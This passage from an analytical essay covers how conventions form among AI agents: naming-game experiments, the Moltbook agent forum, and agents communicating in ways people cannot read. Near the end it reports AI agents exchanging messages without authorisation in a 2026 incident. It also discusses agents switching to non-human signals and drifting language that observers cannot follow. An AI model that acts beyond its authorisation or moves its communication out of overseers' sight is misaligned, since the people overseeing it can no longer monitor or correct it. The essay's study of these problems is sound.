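The stubborn minorities were harder to anticipate. In an earlier experiment with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. That figure would have been nearly right for Claude, where it took 21 per cent, and wrong for every Llama model. One stubborn agent among 48 could overturn a Llama 3 group's use of Q, whereas overturning M in a Llama 2 group took 16 agents out of 24, which is no longer a minority. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone using Q switched to M without any help. (The comparison between models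 is rough. The Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories, and the researchers gave the other groups only 30 rounds to switch, so a smaller minority might have won eventually.)

Knowing which letter a Claude group used before helps predict which letter it will use later. A forecaster can ignore the history of Llama 3.1 groups, however, because they end up using M whichever letter they start with, much as Bostrom imagined civilisations reaching the same attractor.

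### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026 and soon seemed to show much richer customs. Agents announced a religion called Crustafarianism, with 63 seats left for prophets. Others wrote manifestos against humanity or discussed inventing a secret language. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined nine days of posts by 27,269 agents and concluded that the agents had spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

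Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, disputes the word "spontaneously". Most agents on the forum ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. A person could also tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregular each agent's timing was:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

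An agent whose gaps between posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.16. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.5. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this test and 54.8 per cent were under human influence, with the rest in between.

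Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six things that had made the forum famous, and found that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrencies all began with irregular agents. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the middle range. Agents often wrote about "my human", but the forum's instruction file contained that phrase. The evidence about the secret language was mixed.

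Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, so Li checked the test against a security breach that closed the forum for about 44 hours, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Irregular agents made up 88 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that people were actively running them. But the share of autonomous agents also rose sharply in the following days, and Li's explanation, that they needed no manual reconfiguration, conflicts with the first one. Posts about Crustafarianism became about a third as common after the shutdown, which Li also counts as evidence of human effort. The phrase "my human" fell further, to about a quarter of its earlier share, although Li attributes that phrase to the forum's instructions.

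There are stronger reasons to doubt the forum's apparent culture. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media reported that people could also post directly as any agent, so even a perfectly regular agent might have posted a person's words. Human prompting probably explains much of what made headlines, but nobody can say how much.

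Less dramatic habits are better evidence of custom. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that, in a month of records covering 148,000 agents, agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of post that received upvotes, which is at least a simple form of selection. The same research found that agents drifted from the roles their operators had assigned towards behaviour typical of their training data. A forecaster could therefore learn something about a forum of agents from human forums and from how it counts votes.

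The agents rarely had anything like a conversation. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 4.1 per cent and called 88.8 per cent of comments shallow. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether this is a thin imitation of human forums or a kind of social life that doesn't depend on lasting relationships. Customs can spread either way, since someone can copy a stranger's greeting without speaking to them again.

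### Whether people can still read the messages

The customs described so far were easy to read because they consisted of letters from a list or posts in ordinary language. Agents can also communicate in ways that people can't follow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which two agents on a call detected that they were both machines and switched to signalling with sounds. The developers had supplied the sound code, so the agents hadn't invented a language. In other systems, one model can pass another its cache, the numbers it computes while reading a text, so that the models don't have to put everything into words.

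Communicating without human language is attractive because it is faster. Human language carries only tens of bits a second, and at 40 bits a second, a million bits would take nearly seven hours to convey. But bystanders can no longer read the exchange, and they cannot tell from a better task score what the agents communicated. An audit that the same paper cites separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its contents. Either could help or harm, depending on the size of the model.

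Agents may also drift from ordinary language without anyone giving them a code. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained programs to negotiate with each other in English. When both programs kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers trained one program against a fixed partner that imitated people. Many of today's agents don't retrain on each other's messages as they work, which removes one cause of drift, though they can still pick up shorthand from the conversation.

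Such drift is hard to measure because nobody has a complete statistical description of human language to compare it with. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests how well three other language models can follow a model's written reasoning, and treats poor legibility as a sign of drift. It studies single models trained on problems with automatically checkable answers, not messages between agents. It averages the results from the three models because each has probably drifted too, but probably not in exactly the same way. Models that learned from similar text might still share some of their drift, and a machine might follow reasoning that a person can't.

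If models trained in this way found one another's reasoning harder to follow than ordinary models do, the researchers would take that to mean that the direction of drift is unpredictable. If the models instead understood one another better, they might be moving towards a common code, and learning to read one would help a person read the others.

Text can become hard for outsiders to read even when most of its words are familiar. In a 2026 incident, many AI agents exchanged messages without authorisation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators found the messages difficult to interpret without extensive context and relied heavily on AI to analyse them.

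### The effect of shared training

The agents in each naming-game group were copies of one language model, and language models learn from human writing, which makes their behaviour easier for us to recognise. A religion with prophets is a familiar idea whether a person or a model suggests it, and anyone who knows the alphabet can see why agents might tend to begin with A. Machines descended from alien builders would have learned from other records, and we might not recognise which of their actions were customs.

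None of these agents is superintelligent either. The naming game tests how a convention arises among agents that have to coordinate, and the same process might well operate among much more capable machines. It can't test whether we would understand what those machines agreed on, because people wrote the list of possible answers. The agents also remember only five encounters, so they can't develop the enormous, uncompressed customs that Brinkmann and colleagues' argument suggests. A harder test would use agents that had learned to communicate without any human text, let them develop their own signals over a long period, and ask people who hadn't watched the training to predict what the agents would do next.

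Experiments on one model may be a poor guide to the next, even when people build both. Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 about three months apart. When everyone in a Llama 3 group uses Q, the group keeps using it until a stubborn agent interferes, while a Llama 3.1 group soon abandons Q without interference.
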